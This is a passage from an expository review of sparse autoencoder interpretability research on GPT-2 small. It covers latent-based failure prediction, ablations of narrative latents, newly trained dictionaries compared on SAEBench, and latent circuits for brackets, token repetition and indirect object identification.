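A second check asked whether the dictionary helped to predict failure. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random failed prompt above a random successful one:

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
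|---|---|
| Latent 17491 | 0.839 |
| 100 latents that differed most | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| The 768 stream coordinates | 0.929 |

The dictionary made the signal easier to name but added no meaningful predictive power.

In each of five random sets of prompts, the model failed on 75–93% of the prompts about keys, but latent 17491 ranked first in only one set. The three latents that replaced it were all among the five strongest in the original set, where the top five had nearly equal effect sizes. Several latents probably respond to the same prompts, so small differences decide which one ranks first. Without the prompts about keys, only five latents still differed significantly between failures and successes.

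Like dictionary latents, neurons can predict a behavior without having much effect on it. D'Souza found that GPT-2 small's representations of stereotypes are concentrated in a small group of neurons rather than in individual ones, but ablating high-impact neurons barely changed how likely the model was to produce a stereotype.

### Latents for narrative at all twelve layers

*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* ablated a much larger set of latents. It started from 13,530 short passages that language models had rated from 1 to 5 for agency, event sequencing and world building. A passage's narrativity is the average of its three ratings. Across OpenAI's twelve 32,768-latent block-output dictionaries, 695 latents had average values that correlated with narrativity at 0.5 or more.

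The study then removed these latents together from the residual stream at every token except the first:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

where *S* is the set of selected latents. On 394 separate passages rated by people, the resulting loss increase had a correlation of 0.83 with narrativity. For ten random sets of the same size, the average correlation was 0.01.

The ablation shows that the model uses these latents' output to predict narrative text. It doesn't show that they represent narrative, partly because the random sets are a weak control. With 32 active latents per layer, a random set of 695 would average only 0.7 active latents per token across all twelve layers, so removing it would hardly disturb the model. The narrative latents were selected for having higher values on narrative passages, so removing them should do more damage there. A stronger control would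 use latents that fire as often as the narrative latents but follow some other property, such as the amount of dialogue.

The labels add to this doubt. One of the 695 latents has a label about physical spaces and settings, which fits, but another's label is about "punctuation marks, particularly periods and commas". A set of 2,534 MLP neurons selected in the same way gave a correlation of 0.84, so latents were no better than neurons by this measure, although fewer latents were needed.

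Asking the model to write stories would test the labels more directly, but GPT-2 small could not write them coherently enough. In the two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, ablating narrative latents made the stories less narrative. The effects matched the three categories only partly, because ablating agency latents damaged the sequence of events more than ablating event latents did. The study didn't try steering, which would test whether strengthening these latents makes text more narrative.

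### Probes against newly trained dictionaries

The released suites may not be the best dictionaries available, even for prediction alone. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) trained a new design that applies a learned linear transformation to the activation. Unlike Bloom's and OpenAI's dictionaries, it then uses the same direction to detect each latent and to reconstruct the activation.

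They trained two dictionaries for the input of block 7, each with Bloom's width and 64 active latents per token. They trained one on the full activations and the other on only the 512 directions estimated to have the most effect on the model's final layer. A third dictionary, for the output of block 8, had the same width as OpenAI's (32,768) and the same number of active latents (32). For each classification task, they averaged each latent's values over a passage, selected the 1 to 32 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on them.

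On SAEBench's 36 tasks, which include occupations, review sentiment and programming languages, the new dictionaries beat Bloom's and OpenAI's. On a broader collection of 113 datasets, the gains were marginal. Two dictionaries with the same width and similar sparsity can differ in how clearly individual latents isolate a property. The advantage depends on which properties researchers test. Higher accuracy doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses the latents.

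### Circuits built from latents

Knowing how latents affect each other could help explain a computation even when no single latent controls the output. Ge and colleagues built such circuits with their own dictionaries for attention outputs. For the MLPs they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. If the attention pattern is held fixed, each latent's value depends on a weighted sum of the values of earlier latents:

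$$a_u = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_v k_{vu}\, a_v\right)$$

Here *k<sub>vu</sub>* is the strength of the link from latent *v* to latent *u*. The credit of *v* for an output is its value multiplied by how much the output changes per unit of that value. If *v* has a value of 2 and each unit adds 0.5 to the output, its credit is 1. The method works backwards from the output and discards latents whose credit is below a threshold as it goes, so discarded latents pass no credit to earlier ones.

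The circuit for brackets was short. A latent in the output of attention layer 1 fires on text inside square brackets. A latent for "[" raises that latent's value, mostly through one attention head, and a latent for "]" lowers it.

Another circuit repeats a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. After "WebM" has appeared once, GPT-2 small predicts "M" after the next "Web". An attention head attends to the earlier "M" because latents for the current "Web" match latents that mark that "M" as following "Web". The head then copies information about "M" forward. One latent for "M" supplied 35% of the value of the latent that promotes the prediction, and seven others supplied another 33%.

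On indirect object identification, the circuits closely matched the heads that Wang and colleagues had found. They also suggested a difference that the analysis of heads had missed. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the circuit uses latents that mark Mary as the name after "and", but if it begins "When Mary and John", the circuit relies on latents for a central person or object introduced early in the text. The same heads take part in both cases.

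This evidence comes from a few prompts, and Ge and colleagues call their account of the difference non-rigorous. They calculated credit from the links without intervening on the model, and they excluded reconstruction errors, although such errors proved essential to a circuit in Gemma 2 2B. So the circuits are detailed hypotheses about how GPT-2 small solves these examples.

### Discovery without control

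Peng and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that sparse autoencoders are mainly useful for discovering concepts, despite their limitations in steering and circuit analysis. Noroozi and colleagues cite this as a counterpoint to benchmarks on which supervised methods beat sparse autoencoders. The comparison is unequal, since distributed alignment search can find the direction for a city's country only because someone has already decided to look for countries and supplied the answers. Makelov and colleagues also needed to know which names and orders mattered. They acknowledge that the model could use other concepts, and that judging a dictionary by theirs risks applying the wrong standard.

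The work on GPT-2 small gives this defence some support. Ge and colleagues' latents pointed to a difference between two name orders that earlier work had treated alike. Latent 17491 led to the discovery that the object "keys" makes the model fail, a pattern that held in every new set of prompts. A classifier trained on 768 unlabelled coordinates would have predicted the failures just as well, but would not have drawn attention to that word. However, counting the failures for each of the eight objects would have shown the same pattern without a dictionary.

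A dictionary also doesn't need to be as good for discovery as it does for an inventory. A list of candidates can be useful even if half of them are wrong, as long as researchers test each one. But researchers can't tell from the dictionary alone what it leaves out. Makelov and colleagues noticed that the subject names were missing because they already knew, from directions built with labels, that the head used them.
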